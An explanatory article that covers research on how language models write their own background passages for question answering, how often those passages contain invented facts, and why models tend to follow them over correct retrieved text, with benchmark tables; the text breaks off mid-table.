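# Why language models trust background text they wrote themselves

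## How a question-answering model uses the text in front of it

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write more. These models often answer factual questions better when they are given background text on the subject. That text usually comes from an outside source, such as an encyclopedia or a web search, but a model can also write it. In that case, a program first asks a model for a short passage on the question and then asks for an answer that draws on the passage.

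Background passages written by a language model can contain invented facts. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that several models of the time tended to follow such passages even when they were also given a correct one from Wikipedia. The explanation starts with how a model uses any text it is given.

### One word after another

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in everything written so far, which is its context, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. For an input $x$ and an output of tokens $t_1$ to $t_m$, the procedure comes to

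$$P(t_1, \dots, t_m \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

A language model computes P(next token | context), the probability of the next token given all the text before it. The context includes both the user's input and the model's own earlier tokens, and the formula has no term for who wrote which part.

Nearly all current models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a transformer, each position in the text has a query, a list of numbers that the model compares with another list, the key, at other positions. The model turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average the information held at those positions. While writing, a model can draw only on the current position and the ones before it. The design blocks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their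 weights zero. Every earlier token therefore gets some weight, though often a negligible one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that, during writing, the model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all preceding tokens, including both the original input and the model's own output.

If the context contains a sentence naming Martin Ransohoff as a film's producer, the model can use his name when it later has to finish a sentence beginning "The producer was", and "Martin" usually becomes a more likely next word. This can happen whether a user pasted the sentence in, a search engine retrieved it or the model wrote it a moment earlier. Chat systems add markers that show whose turn it is, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. Training can teach a model to give less weight to some kinds of text, but attention itself has no step for checking a sentence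 before using it.

### What a model can answer from memory

A model can also answer with no background text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the model can then reproduce a good deal of factual information from them. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book answer is one that relies only on this memory.

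Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, collected answers that eight models gave without any reference text. Some of the questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 made by filling templates with entries from the database Wikidata. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, and declined 11.0%. GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly and almost never declined.

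Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT "Who was the producer of The Cardinal?" and told it to give its answer in one paragraph and its reason in a second. ChatGPT wrongly named Martin Ransohoff. Otto Preminger produced and directed the 1963 film. In its supporting paragraph, ChatGPT described Ransohoff as a well-known film and television producer of the mid-twentieth century and a co-founder of Filmways, the company behind *The Addams Family*.

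Only the passage's link to *The Cardinal* is false. Ransohoff helped found Filmways in 1952, Filmways made *The Addams Family*, and he was producing feature films in 1963. Someone who spot-checked the passage by looking up Filmways would be reassured.

Xie and colleagues kept wrong answers like this one in their data, reasoning that a model's mistakes come from its weights just as its correct answers do. They also needed an opposing passage for each question. For *The Cardinal*, they took the correct name from PopQA and told ChatGPT to write a short piece of evidence for it, allowing it to make things up. The passage credits Preminger and gets the year, the star (Tom Tryon) and the Academy Award nominations right. ChatGPT therefore wrote both passages, one from its own wrong answer and one from the name it was given, and a reader can't tell from the style which has the right producer.

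### Retriever, generator and reader

Systems that give a model background text divide the work into parts. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) describes a retriever, which searches a large collection for passages relevant to the question, and a reader, which works out an answer from those passages. In that system, the collection was English Wikipedia, cut into more than 13 million blocks. The retriever turned the question and each block into lists of numbers and scored how well they matched. The reader scored each stretch of text within a block as a possible answer. The system added the two scores and returned the stretch with the highest total.

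That reader could only copy words out of a passage. A large language model in the same role writes its answer freely, so it can combine passages, misread them, or ignore them and answer from parametric memory.

The third part is the generator, a language model that writes a passage in response to the question. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* distinguishes three set-ups according to which passages the reader gets.

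In the retrieve-then-read set-up, the reader gets the question and one or more retrieved passages. For *The Cardinal*, a good retriever would fetch an encyclopedia article on the film, which names Preminger. A worse one might fetch an article on the novel the film is based on, which might not mention a producer.

In a generate-then-read system, the generator receives only the question and has no outside collection to search, so anything it adds must come from parametric memory. The same model often serves as both generator and reader. If ChatGPT fills both roles here, the reader receives the Ransohoff passage and could correct the mistake only by using the same memory that produced it.

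In a hybrid set-up, the reader receives both retrieved passages and passages a model wrote from memory. Each kind can fill the other's gaps, because retrieval may miss the relevant text and the model's memory may be wrong or out of date. But the reader will sometimes receive one passage supporting Ransohoff and another supporting Preminger, with no instruction about which to prefer.

### Fabrications and knowledge conflicts

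The statement that Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal* is a fabrication, meaning a specific statement from a model that is false or has no source. Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative definition, which covers any statement without grounds in the training data or the prompt. The Ransohoff claim is a plausible falsehood, so it meets the paper's own definition whatever ChatGPT's training data contained.

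Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to a statistical problem. They think it explains little to say that a model predicting one word at a time starts sentences it cannot finish truthfully, since people also produce one word at a time. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can be used as a classifier that accepts as valid every statement whose probability exceeds some threshold. If that classifier would often fail to tell true from false, the model must also often write falsehoods. Under their assumptions, the rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For example, no pattern in the data lets a model infer one person's birthday from another's, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to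 get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. The same authors argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. When the authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

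Tone gives readers little warning of errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. These figures are for answers, not background passages, but a reader model that looked for words like "possibly" to find the weak points in a passage would probably miss most of them.

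A knowledge conflict arises when two passages, or a passage and the model's parametric memory, support different answers to the same question. A fabrication requires only one statement that doesn't match the facts. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) makes much the same distinction. The Ransohoff passage contains a fabrication on its own, but the conflict arises only when it appears alongside the Preminger passage. Conflicts also occur without any fabrication, for instance when a recent document contradicts a fact that was true when the model was trained.

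*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between supplied text and memory, between two pieces of supplied text, and within memory, when a model answers the same question differently after it is rephrased. A hybrid system can face all three at once. If ChatGPT reads its own passage about Ransohoff beside a retrieved one about Preminger, the two passages conflict, and the retrieved one also conflicts with ChatGPT's memory. If ChatGPT then answers "Ransohoff", an experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone which conflict led to it.

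Newer models still have this difficulty. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven of them on 5,781 examples in which the supplied text contradicted itself, and all seven fell short. They also tended to favour whichever evidence came first, so a fair comparison between two passages has to vary their order.

### The questions and the scoring

Most of the experiments on generated passages use two collections of questions. One of them, *Natural Questions* by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, takes its questions from real, anonymised Google searches of at least eight words. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, then marked the paragraph that answered it and any short answer within that paragraph. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" the short answer is "jet-black". Experts who reviewed the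 annotations put the precision of the short answers at 84%, so the answer key contains some errors.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting about 95,000 questions and their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They searched for supporting documents only afterwards. A typical question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*).

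Both collections originally came with documents. Lee and colleagues removed these, so a system has to find or write its own background. For Natural Questions, they also kept only questions with answers of five tokens or fewer. Their development and test sets together hold 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA, and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* starts from sets of the same sizes.

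How much a model can answer from memory depends partly on where the questions come from. Natural Questions uses Google queries from people who generally didn't know the answer, while TriviaQA uses questions by quiz writers, who knew the answer and, as Lee and colleagues point out, included many hints. This may partly explain why models' answers from memory conflict with the documents less often on TriviaQA. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), the small open model Llama2-7B gave a conflicting answer on 54% of the Natural Questions items and 33% of the TriviaQA items. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 39% and 15%.

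Researchers usually score the answers by exact match, the share of answers that are identical to an accepted answer after some tidying. *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the"; later evaluations also ignore capitalization, so "otto preminger." would count as correct. "Preminger" alone, or a full sentence containing the right name, would fail unless the answer key listed it. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0%, mostly because people disagreed about inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A low score can therefore reflect phrasing as well as ignorance, although a large gap between two conditions with the same questions and the same reader is harder to explain by phrasing.

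### What it means for a passage to convince a model

In these experiments, a passage convinces a reader model when the model's answer follows the passage, whether or not the model holds a belief or feels sure of anything. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tests this by having the reader answer each question three times, using the retrieved passage alone, the generated passage alone, and both together. If the third answer matches the one from the generated passage, the reader has followed the generated passage. With the two passages on *The Cardinal*, an answer of "Martin Ransohoff" would mean that the first passage had convinced the model.

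Models also sometimes fail to follow the text they are given. Xie and colleagues gave each model its own supporting passage as the only evidence and asked the question again. ChatGPT changed its answer on 4.7% of the PopQA questions. For example, it had first named Trudie Styler as Eliot Sumner's mother, but given its own passage, it replied that the information did not mention the mother. The researchers excluded such cases. They kept the *Cardinal* question, which means ChatGPT still answered Ransohoff after reading its own passage.

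That result does not show whether the passage determined the answer. ChatGPT had already named Ransohoff with no passage in front of it, and might have done so again whatever it read. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tries to limit this problem by keeping only questions where each answer appears word for word in the passage it is supposed to come from. But a model's own passage will often contain the answer the model would have given anyway, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot completely remove the influence of memory.

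## How models write their own background, and how much of it is invented

A model can improve its answers by first writing a background passage from memory, even though the passage adds no outside information. *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) showed this and introduced the method, called generate-then-read.

### Two prompts

The method calls a language model twice. The first prompt is "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question, and the model replies with a short passage. The second prompt is "Refer to the passage below and answer the following question", followed by the passage and the question. For "Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics?", the generated passage named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, the winner in 1901, and the model copied his name from the passage in the second call.

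In principle, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a weighted average over every passage $d_i$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_i P(a \mid d_i, q)\, P(d_i \mid q).$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible passages. Yu and colleagues replace it with one passage, written by taking the most probable token at each step, which loses information. Suppose a model would name the wrong film producer in 55% of its passages and the right one in the other 45%. A reader that gets only one passage will probably see the wrong name, with no sign that the right one was nearly as likely.

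In the simplest experiment, InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote a passage and then used it to answer the question. Compared with answering directly, this raised exact match from 20.9 to 28.0 on Natural Questions, from 57.5 to 59.0 on TriviaQA, and from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQuestions, a set built from Google's search suggestions. When InstructGPT instead read a document found through Google, it scored 28.8, 58.8 and 20.4, respectively.

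The paper's best-known scores, 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQuestions, come from a more elaborate system. The researchers trained a separate reader model with 3 billion parameters on each collection's training questions and gave it ten generated passages per question. Ten useful passages are hard to get because a model tends to repeat itself. When asked what type of music Mozart composed, InstructGPT mentioned chamber music in nine of ten passages. To get more varied passages, the researchers grouped similar question-passage pairs from the training data and began each request with five examples from a different group. This added an average of 2.2 points over plain repeated sampling.

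The strongest retrieval system in the comparison gave its reader model 100 Wikipedia passages and scored 67.6 on TriviaQA and 50.5 on WebQuestions. These results are now dated, and even in 2022, only the largest of four InstructGPT models wrote passages that beat retrieved ones.

On Natural Questions, retrieval still scored higher than generated passages, 51.4 to 45.6. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions whose answers change over time. For example, the answer key lists Selena Gomez as the person with the most Instagram followers. The system using generated passages answered Cristiano Ronaldo, which was correct by 2022 but was marked wrong.

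### Statements and recitations

An earlier method, generated knowledge prompting, uses single statements instead of passages. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five handwritten examples, each pairing a question with a helpful fact, and then a new question. One example pairs "penguins have ___ wings" with the statement that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. The researchers avoided "Penguins have two wings" because they wanted statements that turn the question into a short deduction and leave the answer to a second model.

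GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements $k_1, \dots, k_M$ for each question. A second model scored every answer option with each statement in turn, and once with none ($k_0$). The system then chose

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; \max_{0 \le m \le M} P(a \mid k_m, q),$$

which is the option that received the highest probability from any one statement. In one test, a model had to judge the sentence "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others." On its own it accepted the sentence with a probability of 1.00. With the statement that the player with the lowest score wins, it rejected the sentence, again at 1.00. The rule worked here because the statement was true. It has no step for checking truth, so a false statement that moved the probabilities as far would have won in the same way.

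Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, used a method closer to generate-then-read. They showed a model a few questions, each with a suitable passage, and had it "recite" a passage for a new question before answering it. They repeated this 20 times and took the most common answer. Exact-match scores on Natural Questions rose from 25.8 to 28.7 for Google's PaLM-62B and from 31.5 to 35.8 for OpenAI's Codex.

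Some of that gain may come from the vote, since the direct answers had only one attempt. The comparison is fairer on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, because reciting and step-by-step reasoning both used 20 attempts and a vote. PaLM scored 26.5 when it recited, 23.7 when it reasoned step by step, and 20.5 when it answered directly.

### Why writing first can help

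Sun and colleagues compare the model to a student in a closed-book exam who has to give the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may well have memorised the opening digits, 3.1415926535, and can write them out and count to the tenth. A language model is trained mostly to continue ordinary documents, so it may recall a fact more easily by writing the kind of sentence where the fact appeared than by answering a question directly. Yu and colleagues explain their own results the same way.

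Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the extra text mattered by giving their second model random sentences from GPT-3 in place of statements written for the question. On NumerSense, a test of everyday numerical facts, random sentences raised accuracy from 67.5% to 68.5%, while relevant statements raised it to 78.0%. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, random sentences cut accuracy from 39.9% to 21.8%, while relevant statements raised it to 47.3%. So the content mattered, at least for a model without training on the task. A model already trained for such questions scored 85.2% with no statements and 85.3% with them, and did just as well with random sentences.

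The benefit depends on whether the recitation contains the right fact. Sun and colleagues checked each recitation by the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 on 1,024 TriviaQA questions. UL2 answered correctly about 81% of the time when the recitation contained the correct answer and about 21% of the time when it did not. Easy questions account for some of this gap, since a model is more likely both to recite and to answer what it has learned well. For 21% of the questions, none of the 20 recitations contained the answer.

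Sampling less probable words makes recitations more varied, so they can cover more facts, but it also causes more mistakes. To avoid this trade-off, Sun and colleagues trained PaLM to write a heading first, such as "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". They sampled the headings freely, then had the model write each passage with its most probable words. Its Natural Questions score rose from 28.7 to 32.2.

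### Why the gaps fill with specifics

In its passage on the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, InstructGPT wrote that Robert Sean Leonard played the part and is best known as Dr. James Wilson in the television series *House*. The claim about *House* is true, but the model invented the casting. James P. Flynn, who had small parts in several films shot in New England, played the judge.

This kind of error is easy to understand because the model writes word by word. Once the passage reaches "was played by actor", nearly every likely continuation is a name. If the model's weights hold no strong link between the role and Flynn, the probability spreads over other actors, and the software still has to pick a token. Reference works rarely break off mid-sentence to say that the writer doesn't know, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so either. The final answer was Alan Arkin, who does not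 appear in the passage. The reader presumably took his name from another generated passage, which would mean that the generator had named at least two different actors for the same role.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that occur only once in the training data implies that models should make the most errors on obscure subjects. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that pattern in conversations about Wikipedia topics. It used page views from 2015 to 2021 to separate common topics from rare ones, and the text that the open model LLaMA wrote about rare topics was less reliable. LLaMA's error rate also rose as passages got longer. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence because they cover one early model and page views are only a rough guide to what was in its training data.

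Newer models have more facts in memory and still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. Even the most accurate model in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67% of the questions correctly. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calls the share it answers wrongly, instead of declining, its "hallucination rate". The lowest rate on the firm's results page at that time was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, and the next lowest was 12%.

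A low rate is not proof of knowledge, because a model could get one by declining to answer almost every question. Declining is also easier in this test than in generate-then-read, where the model is told to write a background document on the question. Models may therefore guess more often in generate-then-read than these figures suggest.

### Unsupported and false statements

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured invented content in generated passages as part of *Align Documents to Questions*, a study mainly about rewriting retrieved passages. They split each generated passage into separate factual statements and had GPT-4o check each one against the passages retrieved for the same question. On average across four question collections, the retrieved text did not support 33.7% of the statements.

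That figure can include true claims, so it is not a rate of falsehood. A retriever returns only a handful of passages, which cannot contain every true statement about the subject. ChatGPT's passage about *The Cardinal* would fail this check even on its true claim that Martin Ransohoff co-founded Filmways, unless the retriever fetched a page about Ransohoff. Retrieved passages score 0% unsupported because the check compares them with themselves.

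Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure. For each sentence in a passage, they searched for evidence and used a second model to decide whether the evidence supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They applied this to passages for 500 Natural Questions items:

| Source of the passage | Supported | Neither | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia retriever | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
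| LLaMA-65B | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| FLAN-T5 (11B) | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% |

For ChatGPT, the unverified share is about five times the contradicted share. Some of the unverified sentences will also be false, so the contradicted share of 2.8% is best read as a lower bound on the false share. The retriever had an advantage because its passages and much of the evidence came from Wikipedia. The check also worked on whole sentences, and Chen and colleagues warn that models often get smaller details wrong, such as numbers, dates and names.

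Even a clear reference answer can leave room for dispute. Asked "Who wrote the first declaration of human rights?", InstructGPT generated a passage stating that George Mason wrote the Virginia Declaration of Rights in 1776. Yu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the answer key gives the Cyrus Cylinder, an ancient Persian clay object. Mason did draft the Virginia declaration, so the error, if there is one, is in calling it the first. The only support for the answer key in the Wikipedia passage behind it is that Iran's government before the revolution gave the cylinder that title.

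### When an error reaches the answer

Many errors in a passage do no harm because the reader needs only one or two facts from it. In Chen and colleagues' example, LLaMA correctly wrote that Billy Hill composed "The Glory of Love" but made mistakes about who had recorded it later, and the reader answered "Billy Hill". When FLAN-T5 wrote that Irving Berlin was the composer, the reader answered "Irving Berlin".

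This helps explain how less accurate passages led to better answers. The reader got 43.4% of the Natural Questions items right with ChatGPT's passages and 42.0% with LLaMA's, by a measure that accepts rewordings. With retrieved passages it got 36.9%, largely because many of them were off topic. With FLAN-T5's passages, which had far more errors, it got only 32.5%. According to the paper's summary, lower factuality "does not significantly hinder" the final task. That holds on average for the two better generators, but an invented detail can still lead to a wrong answer when the question depends on it.

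Yu and colleagues reviewed 100 Natural Questions items by hand. Their system had answered 49 correctly, and another 29 had a flawed question or an incomplete answer key. They traced eight of the 22 real failures to hallucinated passages.

The 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues shows no overall advantage for either kind of passage. They gave Llama-3-8B five retrieved passages, generated text, or both, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

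| Passages given to the reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 42.6 | 67.6 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 39.1 | 66.1 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 40.3 |
| Both | 41.8 | 68.2 | 32.4 | 24.9 | 41.8 |

Generated text did better on the last two collections, which require the reader to combine facts, and worse on the first two. A second reader, Mistral-7B, averaged 40.8, 40.9 and 42.2. On Natural Questions, adding generated text to the retrieved passages slightly lowered both readers' scores.

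On F1, a stricter score that also penalises extra words, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 45.9 with retrieved passages to 27.5 with generated ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the most likely reason is that the model gave longer answers after reading generated text.

Llama-3-8B scored little more than a point higher when given both retrieved and model-written passages than when given retrieved passages alone. In 2022, Yu and colleagues found an average gain of 5.7 points over retrieval across three collections. Their reader was trained on thousands of questions with such passages and may have learned which ones to rely on, whereas Li's readers had no such training. If each kind of passage supplies answers that the other lacks, a reader that chooses well between them should gain more than a point.

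### Corrected and broken answers

An average can also hide how many individual answers change. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, counted the changes in both directions. They took questions that come with a few sentences of background, including 1,270 from the medical exam collection MedQA. They inserted one piece of text into each question, after a different sentence each time, until they had tried every sentence. The inserted text was blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the model under test, or an explanation by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-Mini.

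Whichever model wrote the explanation saw the background but not the question or the answer options, so that it could not state the answer. Explanations could still influence the outcome. In a law question about whether a mother may testify to what a motorcyclist told her, one self-written explanation called her testimony crucial in establishing "the man's admission of liability". That phrase favours one of the four options, but the background never says that the motorcyclist admitted liability.

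On MedQA, self-written explanations had these effects, where "corrected" and "broken" are percentages of all insertions:

| Model | Accuracy before | Corrected | Broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 21.2 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3B | 52.9 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-4B | 45.7 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 48.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 40.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-8B | 53.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 49.3 |
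| Gemma-27B | 67.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 73.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 73.7 |

Five of the seven models improved, but accuracy can rise just because a model's answers change at random. OLMo-1B gets about four in five questions wrong, so random changes can correct many more answers than they can spoil. Blank space corrected 18.8% of its answers and spoiled 15.3%, almost the same as its own explanations did.

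To separate improvement from disturbance, the researchers computed a margin for each question:

$$m = \log P(\text{correct option}) - \log P(\text{best wrong option}).$$

The margin is positive when the model answers correctly, and each insertion raises or lowers it. The researchers kept the size of every change but chose its direction at random, then counted how many wrong answers would have been corrected and how many right answers broken. They repeated this a thousand times to find the range of each count to expect from text that changes the margin without favouring the correct answer. A method passes if it corrects more answers than the top of the first range and breaks no more than the top of the second.

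On MedQA, self-written explanations passed the test for only one model, Qwen-72B, which gained 0.3 points. Gemma-27B gained 2.5 points but failed because the explanations broke 3.4% of answers, while random directions would have broken at most 2.9%. The test is strict enough that a method can fail even when it helps much more often than it harms. GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations raised Gemma-4B from 45.7% to 55.0% and failed for the same reason, though many users would accept that trade.

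Across all three collections and seven models, self-written explanations passed in 6 of 21 cases, compared with 8 for explanations written by GPT-5.4-Mini and 4 for blank space. Generate-then-read might do better, since its generator is given the question and can supply the fact that the reader needs. For the same reason, any detail it invents is more likely to change the answer.

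## What a model does when its own passage and a retrieved one disagree

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* starts from the observation that a model can answer a question correctly from a retrieved passage, then get it wrong when a generated passage is added to the context. The researchers took the Natural Questions test questions that a model had answered correctly from retrieved text alone, added a generated passage alongside the retrieved one, and asked again. The model then got some of them wrong.

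Overall scores don't show whether the reader took its answer from the generated passage or whether a second passage of any kind confused it. The researchers therefore built a test in which the answer usually shows which passage the reader used.

### How the test works

One question asks which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The correct answer is Rawalpindi.

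For each question, the researchers paired one retrieved passage with one generated passage. The retrieved passage was the top Wikipedia result from Contriever, a widely used retriever. To get the generated passage, they gave a language model the question and asked for "a background context from Wikipedia", which the model had to write from memory. In the main experiment, the same model then acted as the reader. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 2.

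Retrieved passages are usually about 100 words long, while the models tended to write more than 250 words when given no length limit. Length alone might influence a reader, so the researchers put a target length in the prompt. GPT-4 kept to it. The other models often missed it, so the researchers tried several targets for each and kept the one that produced passages closest in length to the retrieved ones. Average lengths then differed by about 3% or less.

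The reader first answered each question twice, once from each passage alone. On the Pakistan question, GPT-3.5 answered "Rawalpindi" from the retrieved passage and "Karachi" from its own. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two answers matched the answer key.

For GPT-4, the 12,367 Natural Questions items yielded 1,120 conflicts in which only the generated passage gave the right answer and 763 in which only the retrieved passage did. The weaker models had more conflicts, and on average about a fifth of each collection passed the filters. The set of questions differs by model because it depends on what the model wrote and how it answered, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

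In the last step, the reader received both passages, in random order, and answered again.

### DiffGR

A final answer follows a passage if it matches the reader's answer from that passage alone. If $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ is the share of final answers that follow the generated passage and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ the share that follow the retrieved one, then

$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}.$$

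Suppose a reader answers 100 questions. It follows the generated passage on 70 and the retrieved passage on 20, and its other ten answers match neither. Its DiffGR is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.70 + 0.20), or about 0.56. DiffGR would be 1 if the reader always followed the generated passage, −1 if it always followed the retrieved passage, and 0 if it followed each equally often.

The calculation leaves out the ten answers that match neither passage. A reader that followed the generated passage on seven questions, the retrieved one on two and neither on 91 would also score 0.56, so the share of answers that match neither passage matters. In the main experiment that share was between 3% and 19%, depending on the model and the questions.

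DiffGR measures which passage a reader relies on, not whether its answers are correct. A perfect reader would score 1 on the questions where only the generated passage is right and −1 on those where only the retrieved passage is right. A reader that chose passages at random would score about 0 on both.

### The readers mostly followed their own passages

Every reader had answered all of these questions correctly when it saw only the passage with the right answer, because the researchers selected the questions that way. With the wrong passage added, the exact-match scores (in percent) were as follows:

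| Generator and reader | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

All four models lost more than three-quarters of their correct answers when the generated passage was wrong, but three of them lost less than a tenth when the retrieved passage was wrong.

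Most of the wrong answers came from the generated passage. When GPT-4's own passage was wrong, it followed that passage in 73.8% of the Natural Questions conflicts and the retrieved one in 17.4%, for a DiffGR of 0.62. Across both datasets, the four models scored from about 0.50 to 0.66 on such questions. A score of 0.60 means the model follows the wrong generated passage four times as often as the correct retrieved one.

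GPT-3.5 answered the Pakistan question with "Karachi". Its own passage opens by giving Karachi as the capital between 1959 and 1967. According to the retrieved passage, the capital "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s" and then to Islamabad, so the reader has to work out that the question is about the temporary capital. The generated passage contains no obvious sign of error, because Karachi is Pakistan's largest city and was its capital until 1959.

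Both models followed their own passage somewhat more often when it was right. On the Natural Questions conflicts, GPT-4 followed its own passage 91% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 70% and 61%. The models had some ability to tell a good passage from a bad one, but they still followed their own passage in most of the cases where it was wrong.

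### Other retrievers and a fixed order

The researchers tested whether the model favored its own passages because Contriever's were hard to use, even though each contained the answer. They tried two other sources of retrieved text on part of Natural Questions, with Llama 2 7B as both generator and reader: BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. On the questions where only the retrieved passage was right, DiffGR was 0.51 with BM25, 0.50 with Contriever and 0.47 with the human-chosen passages. Even with the human-chosen passages, the model followed its own wrong passage nearly three times as often as the correct one.

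The comparison covers only Llama 2 7B, which had the weakest preference of the four models. Still, the differences between retrievers were small, so poor retrieval is unlikely to explain the main result.

Passage order had a modest effect. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, DiffGR on Natural Questions was 0.70 when the generated passage came first and 0.67 when the retrieved one did. On TriviaQA the figures were 0.68 and 0.56. Even at 0.56, the result most favourable to the retrieved passage, GPT-3.5 followed the wrong passage about three and a half times as often as the right one.

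Order can matter much more when two passages are nearly identical. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a true statement and a false copy that differed only in the value it stated, such as the minimum wage in a given state and year. The questions were multiple-choice, with an option for insufficient information. On questions they could already answer without supplied text, the models chose the false value in 38.1% of cases when the false statement came first and in 3.9% when it came second.

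Position had a very large effect there, probably because the wording gave the models no other reason to favour either statement. GPT-3.5's preference for its own passages barely depended on position, which suggests that something else about the passages outweighed it. According to *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, the preference arises mainly because generated passages resemble the question more closely and because retrieved passages break off before completing a thought. The paper finds that agreement with the model's memory is not the main cause. The readers also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly.

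### Comparison with blind trust

Preferring generated passages is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4's own passage was right in 1,120 of its 1,883 Natural Questions conflicts, so a program that always copied the generated passage's answer would score 59.5%. GPT-4 should beat that score by a clear margin if reading both passages helps it.

The paper does not make this comparison, but its figures allow it. GPT-4 scored 91.34% on the 1,120 questions and 17.69% on the other 763, so its overall score was

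$$\frac{0.9134 \times 1120 + 0.1769 \times 763}{1883} \approx 61.5\%.$$

The same calculation for every model gives these results:

| Questions and model | Conflicts, generated passage right | Conflicts, retrieved passage right | Score from always following the generated passage | Reader's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT-4 | 1,120 | 763 | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 1,337 | 857 | 60.9% | 61.8% |
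| Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B | 1,441 | 1,336 | 51.9% | 55.8% |
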